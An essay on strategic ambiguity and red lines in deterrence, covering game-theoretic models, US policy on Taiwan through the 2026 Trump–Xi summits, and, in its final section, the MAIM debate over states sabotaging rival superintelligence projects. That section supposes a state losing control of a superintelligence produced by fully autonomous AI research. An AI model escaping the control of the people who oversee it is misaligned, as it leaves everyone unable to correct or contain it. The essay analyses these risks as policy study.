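# Strategic ambiguity: deliberate vagueness as deterrence, and its use in AI policy

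## How an unclear threat can deter, and what a clear red line does instead

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving unclear whether, when or how one will respond to another party's act, in order to influence others while keeping one's options open. The best-known example is American policy on Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. The United States does not say whether it would fight for the island. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes the theory as keeping all parties guessing about whether, and how far, American forces would intervene. Governments have also been deliberately vague about nuclear weapons and alliances. In AI policy, governments that threaten rival projects and companies that promise to hold back dangerous models must also decide how precisely to commit themselves.

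Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to lose more than they gain. It depends on credibility, the degree to which others believe that one will carry out a threat or keep a promise. Credibility is hard to achieve because carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to address this: bind oneself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure of what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. Binding oneself and putting up a forfeit lead towards the red line, a stated act or threshold that is supposed to trigger a stated response, while making the victim unsure leads towards strategic ambiguity.

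### Four kinds of ambiguity

A government can leave open whether it will respond at all, as the United States does over Taiwan. It can promise a response but keep the trigger vague, so the other side does not know how far it can go. It can name the trigger but keep the response vague, as President George H. W. Bush did in January 1991 when he warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for using chemical weapons, without saying whether he meant a nuclear strike. Or it can hide its capabilities, as Israel does by never confirming that it has nuclear weapons. An inspector could check whether an arsenal exists, but not how a government will respond, because nobody has made that choice yet.

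A country can deter attack by leaving doubt about whether it has weapons, even when it has none. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s, but Saddam refused to remove all suspicion because he thought that doing so would embolden his enemies. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, borrowed the phrase "deterrence by doubt" for this strategy and modeled it. In their model, a big power, A, must decide whether to attack a small power, B, which may have invested in advanced weapons and can refuse inspections.

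In a simplified version of the model, country A believes that country B has weapons with probability *q*. A gains *a* by attacking, but also loses *c* if B has weapons. If A holds back, it loses *d* if B has weapons, since B might share them with terrorists. A therefore attacks when *a* is greater than *q*(*c* − *d*). If A knows that B is unarmed, *q* is zero, and A will attack for any gain. If A is unsure, a small gain is no longer enough. B gets some of the protection of weapons without acquiring them, so it has less reason to arm. Forcing inspections on B would remove that protection and push B to arm. Ambiguity can therefore replace arming, and for some parameter values it leaves both countries better off.

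The drawback is that A will sometimes guess wrong. If A's gain lies between *q*(*c* − *d*) and *c* − *d*, it attacks when unsure whether B is armed, but would hold back if it knew B was armed. B cannot always prevent this by displaying its weapons. In the model, B has a small chance of being a "crazy" type who would hand weapons to terrorists, and A may take the display as evidence of that type and attack.

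The benefit of ambiguity also depends on what weapons cost. If they are very expensive, B will not arm even under full inspection, so A gains nothing from leaving B's arsenal in doubt. If they are cheap, B will very probably arm anyway, and an opportunistic A prefers to know whether it has. Ambiguity helps every type of A only when the cost is between these extremes. It also deters only if B sometimes arms, because otherwise everyone would know that B was bluffing.

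### The case for a clear threat

When the other side doubts how the threatener will respond, the classic advice is to remove that doubt. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Many deterrent threats would harm both sides if carried out, so the threatener has no incentive to act on them. Once the other side has acted, the threat has failed, and punishment would only add to the damage. The threatened party knows this and looks for excuses the threatener could later use for not acting. Each excuse it finds makes the threat less credible. If the limits are vague, both sides will have an interest in agreeing that nobody has crossed them.

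Schelling's remedy was to leave as little room for judgment as possible. A threat should be tied to visible actions rather than intentions, even if that makes it somewhat arbitrary, as when the law punishes carrying a weapon instead of using it. The effect of the punishment should also be visible to everyone. Certainty helps because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

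The wars usually cited as failures of ambiguity cannot show how often it fails, because the list leaves out vague promises that were followed by peace. The political scientist Brett Benson collects the usual examples in *Constructing International Security*, though he goes on to defend ambiguity. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee. Weak commitments to Czechoslovakia and Poland failed to stop Germany in 1938 and 1939. Critics also say that mixed American signals in 1990 opened the way for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

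*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020) models a defender who cannot be sure who attacked, or whether an attack took place. This defender deters attacks better if it can commit to a retaliation plan beforehand, but the best plan does not always call for more retaliation after every signal.

Writers on strategy also cite Schelling in favour of uncertainty. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, has applied his idea of managed uncertainty to Taiwan. That idea comes from a different argument, in the chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" of Schelling (1980), *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960. No sane government would choose a nuclear war over a limited quarrel, so a threat to choose one is hard to believe. But a government can believably threaten to start or join a smaller fight that might get out of hand. Schelling compared this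 to rocking a boat, where either passenger can make capsizing more likely though neither wants it.

When a threat leaves something to chance, the uncertainty lies in events rather than in anyone's will. A government practising strategic ambiguity keeps its decision until the last moment, while one that leaves something to chance has already given part of the decision away. The objection about loopholes therefore has little force against such a threat, because the government no longer controls much of what follows. Schelling accepted that the odds would be partial, writing that to ask whether a trip wire works or does not work is to mistake two extremes for "a more complicated range of probabilities".

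A threat that relies on chance still has a credibility problem. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that can turn nuclear by accident, with a risk that grows the longer the war lasts. This risk makes war less attractive to the challenger, which helps deterrence, but also to the defender, who may then need larger conventional forces to convince others that it would fight at all.

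### Moral hazard and the reply to Schelling

Schelling's objection concerns a threatener and an adversary, but a promise to defend someone else adds a third party, the protected partner. The partner may use the promise as cover to provoke the adversary, hoping to win concessions while its protector bears the risk. This is moral hazard, the tendency of a protected party to take more risks, or do less for itself, because someone else will bear the consequences. A protector who worries about this needs dual deterrence, which means deterring both the adversary from attacking and the partner from provoking an attack.

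Benson argues that theories which treat vague promises as irrational leave out the defender's ally. If there are only two parties, an adversary who sees a half-hearted promise concludes that the defender does not mean to fight. Once the ally is included, the adversary could also explain the promise as the defender's way of restraining its ally, so a loophole need not mean the defender lacks resolve. Benson uses this point to answer the 1960 version of Schelling's objection. Schelling's example was the island of Quemoy, which a 1954 American treaty with Taiwan neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded.

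States regularly write vague promises on purpose, though they more often promise defence under a stated condition. Benson counted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to a member. Of these, 74 promised defence whatever happened, 139 promised it only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46, fewer than one in five, were ambiguous, meaning that no member had an automatic duty to intervene. These counts don't show which kind of promise kept the peace.

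In Benson's theory, the choice depends on how powerful the defender is, how much it values the partner's security, whether the two want the same outcome to the dispute, and whether outsiders can see who began the hostilities. Powerful defenders face the greatest risk from moral hazard because their help is worth the most. They cannot easily solve this by promising only a little help, because once they are in a war they will have strong reasons to win it.

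Benson models a vague promise as a public commitment to intervene with a probability fixed in advance. In a fanciful example, a defender who wanted the odds to be 25% could promise to fight if two randomly chosen world leaders were taller than a third. Real alliances come closest to this when they hand the decision to an outside body. Such a promise is as credible as a firm one because the defender has no decision left to make later. But it also removes the freedom that most governments want from strategic ambiguity. An actual policy of "perhaps" leaves the decision with the government, which again raises Schelling's question of why it would fight once the attack has happened.

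### An illustration with numbers

Uncertainty about whether a defender will intervene can restrain both an attacker and the partner under the defender's protection, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the attacker gains 10 if nobody opposes it and loses 30 if the defender intervenes. If the attacker puts the chance of intervention at *p*, its expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. This is zero at *p* = 25%, so the attacker holds back if *p* is 25% or more. The partner gains 4 by provoking a fight if the defender comes to its aid and loses 6 if not. Its expected gain is 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 6, so it holds back if *p* is 60% or less. Any shared estimate between 25% and 60% therefore restrains both. A firm guarantee would restrain the attacker but not the partner, and a declaration of neutrality would do the reverse.

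If the attacker grows stronger, so that it would lose only 5 if the defender intervened, its expected payoff from attacking becomes 10 − 15*p*. It then holds back only if it believes the chance of intervention is at least about 67%. The partner still becomes reckless above 60%, so no belief that the two share can restrain both.

| Chance of intervention | Attacker expects | Stronger attacker expects | Partner expects from provoking |
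|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 8.5 | −5 |
| 25% | 0 | 6.25 | −3.5 |
| 40% | −6 | 4 | −2 |
| 60% | −14 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | −22 | −2 | 2 |

A defender can deter both sides without being vague by making a conditional commitment, such as a promise to defend its partner only if the partner did not provoke the attack. An unprovoked attacker then faces certain intervention and expects to lose 5, while a partner that provokes an attack faces certain abandonment and expects to lose 6, so both hold back. This works only if the defender can tell who started the fight. Along a border with constant skirmishes, it may not be able to, and each side will try to make the other look like the aggressor.

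The alternative is for the two parties to hold different beliefs, ideally with the attacker expecting the defender to intervene and the partner expecting to stand alone. A defender could try to arrange this by telling them different things in private, but Benson doubts this would last, since both would recognize the tactic. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a model of great-power guarantees, produces the same split with a single policy. It relies on ambiguity "in the Ellsberg sense", after Daniel Ellsberg, who showed that people avoid bets whose odds they do not know. Models often assume that such people judge each option by the worst odds they consider possible.

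In the case of the stronger attacker, the defender's policy leaves everyone thinking that the chance of intervention is between 30% and 80%. The attacker acts on its worst case, 80%, at which it expects to lose 2, so it does not attack. The partner acts on its worst case, 30%, at which it expects to lose 3, so it does not provoke the attacker. In the model, China acts as if the United States would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan acts as if the United States would not.

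Much of this depends on both parties being cautious in this way. If the stronger attacker assumed the middle of the range, 55%, it would expect to gain 1.75 and would attack. An attacker that trusted its own intelligence reports might also settle on a narrower range than the defender hoped for.

*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* argues that only a great power sufficiently stronger than its competitor can use this strategy. Once the competitor becomes about as strong, it can offer guarantees of its own, and the partner may change sides. To keep the partner, the defender then makes a firm promise, even though this somewhat weakens deterrence. In the model, this is one reason great powers take on more commitments as they approach parity, as the United States and the Soviet Union did through NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The argument applies only if the partner could turn to another defender, and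 Benson held that Taiwan had none.

### What a red line costs

A red line shows the other side what it must not do and, by implication, what it may do. An adversary can respond with salami tactics, which *Credible Commitments* describes as steps too small to trigger the threatened action. Companies do something similar when they design chips to fall just under an export limit. Schelling advised against defining aggression by a single critical amount. A series of small threats, each tied to a small step, is easier to believe than one large threat at the end. In his example, a man who means to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. This advice helps only where the defender can make its responses as small as the adversary's steps.

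A red line also puts the reputation of the leader who draws it at stake. Theorists use the term "audience costs" for the damage a leader suffers by making a public threat and then backing down. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) treats them as one of two standard ways to signal resolve, the other being to spend resources visibly and early. The risk of this damage makes the threat believable, so a leader cannot gain the credibility without taking the risk. If the adversary crosses the line anyway, the leader must either act, perhaps against the national interest, or lose face. Ambiguity softens this choice but does not always remove it. Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* points out that challenging a commitment can raise its value and leave the guarantor with less freedom than it thought it had kept.

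President Barack Obama faced both problems in Syria. In August 2012, during the country's civil war, he said the United States would regard "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" as "a red line", and that crossing it would change his calculus.

Obama's red line was meant to restrain the government of Bashar al-Assad, which held Syria's chemical weapons. Small attacks followed, and by June 2013 the White House had concluded that Assad's forces had used chemical weapons several times and killed 100 to 150 people. It responded by giving the rebels more aid. In August, rockets carrying sarin killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, by the American government's count. Obama announced that he had decided on air strikes but would first ask Congress, where the strikes had little support. Before Congress voted, the United States and Russia agreed on a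 plan under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. The last of it left the country in June 2014.

Critics say the episode damaged credibility because Assad tested the line in small steps, then plainly crossed it, and the promised punishment did not come. Some add that this encouraged Russia to seize Crimea the following spring, but that claim is hard to test because Russia had strong reasons of its own. Obama's defenders reply that merely threatening force removed more chemical weapons than air strikes could have destroyed.

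The two readings differ because one is about deterrence and the other is about disarmament. The red line failed as deterrence, because Assad's forces did what it forbade. The threat of strikes largely worked as pressure to disarm, which it could not have done if nobody in Damascus or Moscow had believed it. Even that success was incomplete. In April 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun, and President Donald Trump ordered a missile strike on the air base used for the attack. The case is also weaker evidence against clear threats than it seems, because Obama said only that "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used would change his calculus. He didn't specify how much would cross the line or how he would respond. He had staked his reputation in public, as a red line requires, but without the precision that Schelling thought would make one believable.

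## US policy on defending Taiwan

### From the 1954 treaty to the Taiwan Relations Act

The United States once had a treaty obligation to help defend Taiwan. After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan but kept Quemoy, Matsu and other islands just off the mainland coast. In a mutual defence treaty of December 1954, the United States declared that it would act to meet an armed attack on Taiwan or the nearby Pescadores. The treaty left any other territory to later agreement, so it was unclear whether American forces would fight for Quemoy and the other offshore islands.

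John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to leave unclear whether the United States would defend Quemoy. A promise to defend it might have drawn the United States into a war over an island within range of Chinese artillery, and a refusal would have invited China to take it. Historians call this approach "deterrence by uncertainty". Dulles also wanted to restrain Chiang, who hoped to reconquer the mainland. In notes exchanged alongside the treaty, Chiang's government accepted that it would use force from its territory only by joint agreement, except in emergency self-defence.

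In August 1958 China began shelling Quemoy heavily. The US Navy escorted supply ships towards the island but did not fire on the mainland, and the crisis eased within weeks. China had attacked Quemoy, which the US had made only a vague promise to defend, and not Taiwan, which it had explicitly promised to defend. This may not show that explicit promises deter better, because Quemoy, which Taiwan still holds, is only a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, while more than 100 kilometres of sea protect Taiwan. China might have made the same choice whatever the US had promised.

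President Jimmy Carter recognized the government in Beijing on 1 January 1979 and gave a year's notice to end the defense treaty with Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act, which became law that April, declares that the United States would view with grave concern any attempt to settle Taiwan's future through non-peaceful means, among which it counts boycotts and embargoes. The act requires the United States to make available the weapons Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability", in amounts that the president and Congress decide, and to maintain its own capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. If a threat arises, the president must inform Congress, and together they decide on "appropriate action".

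The Act does not require that action to be military. The government must maintain the capacity to resist, but it has not promised to use it. According to Illinois State University, the United States refuses to say what would trigger an armed response. The Act's definition of Taiwan names the main island and the Pescadores but not Quemoy or Matsu.

To calm Taipei, the Reagan administration gave it the Six Assurances in 1982, after telling Beijing that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. It said the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending the sales, to consult Beijing about them, or to revise the Taiwan Relations Act. It also said the United States would not mediate between the two sides or press Taipei to negotiate, and had not changed its position on sovereignty over the island, but the assurances did not address whether it would defend Taiwan militarily.

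The assurance about consultation is also weaker than people often think. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026) describes it as an agreement not to consult Beijing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) instead states that the United States "had not agreed to consult", which matches the original. Reagan was describing what his government had conceded by 1982, and Congress never turned the assurances into law.

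No statute or executive order establishes strategic ambiguity, as ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs. Clarity* (2025) points out, though every president since Richard Nixon has broadly followed it. The policy rests on documents that leave open whether the United States would defend Taiwan and on presidents declining to say, so a president can change it by answering the question.

The United States worked more actively to restrain both sides after 1995–96, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan and President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. Yuan-kang Wang (2013) writes that Washington then adopted dual deterrence, warning and reassuring both Taipei and Beijing. In 2001 President George W. Bush said the United States would do "whatever it took" to help Taiwan defend itself. According to *Decoding the Rhetoric*, a commentary from China's state-run *Global Times* published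 in translation by Watching America, he became more guarded when Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, pushed towards independence.

### The debate over an explicit promise

Since 2020, a growing number of American writers and members of Congress have called for strategic clarity, an explicit promise to defend Taiwan. Supporters of ambiguity worry first about moral hazard, because Taiwanese leaders who were sure of American help might declare formal independence, which Beijing has said would justify force. Supporters of clarity reply that committed separatists are a small minority in Taiwan and that leaders of both its main parties choose their words carefully. Surveys support this reply, including *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait* (Kafura, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which found that both the Taiwanese and American publics preferred the status quo.

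However, that preference may itself depend on doubt about American help. The political scientist Austin Horng-en Wang and his co-authors analysed 14 survey waves from 2002 to 2022, with 16,494 respondents, according to a summary by UNLV, his university. More and more people identified as Taiwanese, yet their preferences about relations with China stayed much the same. The researchers' explanation is that those preferences depend on how people judge the military strength of the United States, China and Taiwan. People who hold back because they fear losing a war might hold back less if they were sure of American support.

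Ambiguity can only restrain people who doubt that the United States would defend them, and many in Taiwan do not. The Diplomat (2020) reported a poll in which just over 60% expected American protection after an unprovoked attack, and nearly as many, 53.2%, expected it even if Taiwan caused the war by declaring independence. IGCC, a University of California institute, discusses another survey, in which 43% expected help if Taiwan unilaterally tried to change the status quo. These answers fit poorly with the Ellsberg model, in which Taiwan plans as though the United States would stay out, though Taiwan's leaders may be more cautious than the people polled.

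The case for clarity rests more on China's growing strength. In *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*, Turpin (2026) argues that ambiguity belonged to a Cold War bargain with a weak China that shared an enemy with the United States. He thinks that hiding American resolve invites miscalculation now that China has both the means and the motive to attack. Higgins (2023), a US Army officer, likewise thinks the policy sends a confusing message that emboldens Beijing. Taiwan News reported in 2023 that Raymond Kuo of RAND says ambiguity works only if the United States has decisive military power over both China and Taiwan, if both want war more than it does, and if neither is irrationally committed to fighting. The numerical example above shows, with its stronger attacker, why the balance of power matters.

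China's growing strength, however, also makes a US promise to defeat it less convincing. Opponents of clarity say that conflicts elsewhere and a weakened industrial base would stop the United States from moving enough forces to the region quickly. Beijing might read a promise without those forces as a bluff and test it by seizing the offshore islands of Quemoy or Matsu. A weak response would then damage American credibility more than if the United States had made no promise. An explicit promise would therefore have to settle whether it covers the islands, a question Dulles deliberately left open. This objection is strongest against a promise made without a military build-up, but a large build-up beforehand would take years and might persuade Beijing to act sooner.

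Some supporters of clarity say an explicit promise to defend Taiwan would change little, since Chinese planners already expect American forces to intervene. If they are right, the promise would add little deterrence and would mainly reassure allies and offend Beijing.

China pressures Taiwan mostly through gray-zone tactics, which are coercive acts short of war, such as military flights and coast guard patrols around the island. Chang-Liao and Fang (2021) warn that a shift to clarity could lead to rapid escalation. They argue, in ChinaTalk's summary, that it might push Chinese leaders from gray-zone tactics to more aggressive military ones while leaving the United States fewer ways to respond. A promise that covered a Chinese patrol boat stopping a merchant ship would oblige the United States to risk war over a small act. A promise that left out such acts would invite China to make gains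 through a series of them, an approach known as salami tactics. A Taiwanese defence scholar quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Strategic clarity best way to counter China's gray zone warfare* (2023) nevertheless favours clarity as the answer to gray-zone tactics.

Ambiguity can also leave America's partners unprepared, because allies who doubt that the United States will fight have less reason to make costly plans to join it. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *The risks of ambiguity* cites Kuo's argument that the same doubt makes it harder to persuade Taiwan's government to rebuild its defences around an asymmetric strategy, which relies on cheaper weapons that a larger invader would struggle to destroy. Defenders of the policy answer that a firm American promise could make allies fear being dragged into a war. Doubt may even push allies to do more. FPRI reports that Japan has toughened its stance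 on Taiwan's security in recent years, particularly under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, although Washington has made no formal promise.

### Dual clarity and the survey evidence

Dual clarity is the middle position, in which the United States would promise to respond to a Chinese attack and also state that it opposes a unilateral declaration of independence by Taiwan. An opinion article in Taiwan News proposes this version, while ChinaTalk describes a stricter one in which the United States would protect Taiwan only if Taiwan did not declare independence.

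Survey experiments show why a condition on US support might matter. Johnston, Tsai and colleagues (2021) surveyed random samples of Taiwan's population for *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity*. In November 2019 they asked people to imagine that China had attacked. Each respondent received one of six scenarios, in which the United States stayed neutral, hesitated or intervened, and Taiwan had or had not already declared independence. Respondents rated their willingness to fight on a ten-point scale. Willingness rose as the American response became firmer, and was lower if Taiwan had declared independence.

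This is evidence against the argument that a firm US promise would make Taiwan neglect its own defence. But survey respondents can say they would fight without committing to anything, and the experiment did not measure whether they would accept higher taxes or longer military service.

In November 2020 the same researchers varied the certainty of American help and asked people about independence. About 39% were at least somewhat likely to support independence when help was uncertain, and about 47% when it was certain. Clarity therefore made people more willing to resist China, and also more willing to support the step most likely to provoke it. However, the question concerned support for independence after China had used force, when deterrence would already have failed, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a promise of help would tempt Taiwan to provoke an attack.

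In another experiment from late 2020, which did not assume that a war had begun, *Taiwanese public opinion on the Chinese and US military presence* found that people became more supportive of formal independence after seeing American aircraft in the area. Chinese aircraft affected them less. This suggests that visible American support can encourage the pro-independence attitude that ambiguity is meant to discourage, though a shift in public opinion does not mean that the government will declare independence.

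Austin Horng-en Wang tested dual clarity in a survey experiment in Taiwan. According to ChinaTalk, ambiguity and dual clarity had similar effects, both reducing support for formal independence. Wang concluded that the public would give up some support for independence in exchange for stronger American backing. If Taiwan's government would make the same trade, the United States could restrain Taipei without leaving Beijing unsure whether it would defend Taiwan. Johnston and colleagues similarly expect deterrence to be strongest when the United States commits to both defending Taiwan and preventing formal independence, assuming that Beijing mainly wants to prevent independence.

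It is hard to define what would end a US promise to defend Taiwan. A formal declaration of independence would be obvious, but Beijing also objects to smaller steps. In 2007, a planned referendum in Taiwan on joining the United Nations brought Beijing and Taipei close to a crisis. If any such step ended the promise, Beijing would have a say in when it applied, but limiting the condition to a formal declaration would leave Taipei free to take the smaller steps.

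### What decades without war can show

Johnston and colleagues note that without access to internal decision-making in Beijing and Taipei, it is hard to tell whether ambiguity deterred either side. Defenders of the policy often point out that China has not invaded, but for much of the time since 1979 China lacked the ships and aircraft for an invasion, and it had growing trade to lose. Taiwan's leaders had their own reasons not to declare independence, starting with voters who preferred the status quo. The policy has also varied too little over that time to show clearly what either government would have done under a different one.

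Between August 2021 and September 2022, President Joe Biden said four times that the United States would defend Taiwan or had a commitment to do so. Each time, officials said that US policy had not changed. China protested but did not blockade or invade the island. Its largest military exercises in that period followed House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022, rather than any of Biden's remarks.

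China did not escalate at once after Biden said in an interview that the US would defend Taiwan, which is evidence against the claim that any explicit promise would force it to. But Beijing could dismiss his answer as a slip because officials soon qualified it, and it could not do that with a treaty or a formal declaration. The absence of an attack also does not show that Biden's words deterred one, just as decades of peace do not show that ambiguity works, because China might not have attacked anyway.

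### Trump and the 2026 summits

After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump said that Xi had asked whether the United States would defend Taiwan. "I said I don't talk about that," Trump told reporters, adding that only he knew the answer. He also called the Six Assurances "a long way" in the past. He had discussed arms sales with Xi and was holding a package of about $14 billion "in abeyance", which he called a "negotiating chip".

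Trump also complained that Taiwan's government was "going independent because they want to get into a war", although President Lai Ching-te had not declared independence. FPRI suggests that Trump might therefore blame Taiwan for a crisis and decide that it had not met the implicit condition for American help. Dual clarity faces the same risk, since the president would decide whether Taipei had broken the condition. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that policy had changed and said that forcing unification would be a "terrible mistake".

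Xi visited the White House in September and urged Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, which would go further than the traditional US position of not supporting it. Trump did not adopt the wording, according to the German Marshall Fund. He said afterwards that they had not spent much time on Taiwan and that Xi "understands very much how I feel" (Chew, 2026, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*). The White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan.

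Congress informally cleared the arms package in January, but by 9 November the White House had still not sent the required formal notification. The administration cited its own need for munitions in the war with Iran. Analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) said the delay might also be because Trump and Xi were due to meet twice more before the end of the year.

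Analysts disagree about whether Trump's approach is still strategic ambiguity. Wu Yu-shan, a political scientist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, said in June that Trump had returned to the traditional policy after Biden's move towards clarity (Washinmura, 2026). FPRI calls Trump's approach "unstrategic ambiguity" because his statements conflict with one another and with long-standing commitments.

Intentions alone cannot settle this, because Beijing and Taipei see only what American leaders say and do. Contradictory signals might even deter, since in the Ellsberg model a wider range of possible responses can restrain both sides. But the direction of the signals also matters. Biden's remarks gave both sides reason to think American intervention more likely, while Trump's have given them reason to think it less likely. Trump's remarks may make Taipei more careful, but they also give Beijing less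 reason to fear intervention.

The arms package is harder to defend as strategic ambiguity. A president's silence about how he would respond to an attack gives Beijing a reason not to attack, but calling Taiwan's weapons a negotiating chip invites it to bargain over them, perhaps by offering concessions on trade. The German Marshall Fund says China already takes the hold on the package as proof that it can influence when the US sells arms to Taiwan.

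Earlier presidents also delayed weapons for Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund counts this as the fourth major disruption in 21 years and says the delays often stemmed from concern about cooperation with Beijing. Trump has gone further by openly calling the weapons a bargaining tool. FPRI cautions that his statements often don't lead to action and that Congress and many officials still support Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund recommends that the administration notify Congress quickly, starting with a small part of the package, because the longer the hold lasts, the more angrily Beijing will react when it is lifted.

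## US–China AI: threats against rival projects and limits on chip exports

The United States and China may come to deter each other from building the most powerful AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that each would sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. In their view, a government that expected its project to be sabotaged before it succeeded would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

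Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to act beforehand, based on what a rival's project might become. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state can expect to lose its project "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". Action therefore depends on another government's belief, which the state building the AI can only guess at.

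They single out an "intelligence recursion" as the act worth deterring. They define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. In their example, a developer builds an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think a state that attempted an intelligence recursion at full speed would very probably lose control of the result.

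*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for rivals to "clarify the escalation ladder", the series of steps from spying to open attack, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Under MAIM, rivals would thus be clearer about the response than about the trigger.

### Red lines that a rival cannot monitor

David Abecassis agrees that states will not sit idle, but doubts that this threat would restrain them. His essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI development. He writes that deterrence requires a red line that the deterrer can monitor and communicate, and that the opponent must cross to take the unwanted action. The deterrer must also be able and willing to act, and the opponent must respond to incentives and have more to lose from the threat than to gain from the action.

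Abecassis illustrates these conditions with Taiwan, where the implicit red line is a large-scale Chinese attack. Everyone would see such an attack, but progress in automating AI research is harder to observe because it happens inside a company's computers.

A line at fully automated research also comes very late. Some people expect that once AI does all the research, progress will be too fast for a rival to notice and respond, and even slower progress would leave little margin for error. Companies approach the line gradually, as each new model speeds up their researchers a little more, so they can use salami tactics without meaning to. Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, would catch ordinary products, because a model that programs better is probably also better at AI research. A foreign intelligence service would also have to judge a model's abilities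 from outside, when even its developers cannot reliably predict them and often extend them after training.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see, and it could see that activity only after the threat had secured inspections.

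Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), centres on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. Governments can track chips, computing power and data centres, but these may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model built with far less money and infrastructure than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Research is also hard to monitor because it is spread over many companies and sites. Spying on it can itself cause a crisis, because the access a state uses to monitor a rival also lets it steal the rival's work.

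Arnold fears that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. It might also miss a new model design and fail to act in time. Each side would also have a reason to strike first, because it would know that the other might strike on poor information.

A hypothetical example shows how often a frightened government might attack a harmless project. Suppose it expects to lose 100 if a rival achieves dominance, and 10 if it sabotages the rival's project, whether or not the project was dangerous. If it puts the chance of danger at *p* and sabotage always works, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it attacks whenever *p* is above 10%. If it attacked a series of projects that each had a 20% chance of being dangerous, four out of five targets would be harmless on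 average. If sabotage removed only half the danger, the expected loss from attacking would be 10 + 50*p*, and the government would attack only if *p* were above 20%.

Under MAIM, uncertainty about how advanced a state's AI project is can provoke an attack, whereas in Baliga and Sjöström's model of hidden weapons, uncertainty about whether a weak state is armed protects it. A government with a harmless project therefore has reason to open it to inspection, while one close to a breakthrough has reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced, as Arnold expects.

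### "Ambiguity can be an asset"

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to these critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. If a red line at recursion still proved too late, inspections would let states commit to earlier ones. They also argue that many of the dangers Arnold describes would exist without MAIM because they come from the race itself. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates those dangers, but a government acting on MAIM would still need the information that Arnold thinks it will lack.

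More broadly, they reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. "Deterrents can be ambiguous, and ambiguity can be an asset," they write, and they list strategic ambiguity as a tool alongside red lines and continuing talks. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have not said how destructive it would have to be. No rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws also often use deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still constrain people.

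The power grid is a weak comparison because a blackout is visible. The victim would know that something had happened, even if it did not immediately know who was responsible, and the attacker would know that it had gone beyond ordinary business. A company that automates more of its research each month gives no such signal. The lack of an attack on the grid also does not show that the vague threat prevented one, just as decades without an invasion of Taiwan do not show that ambiguity worked there.

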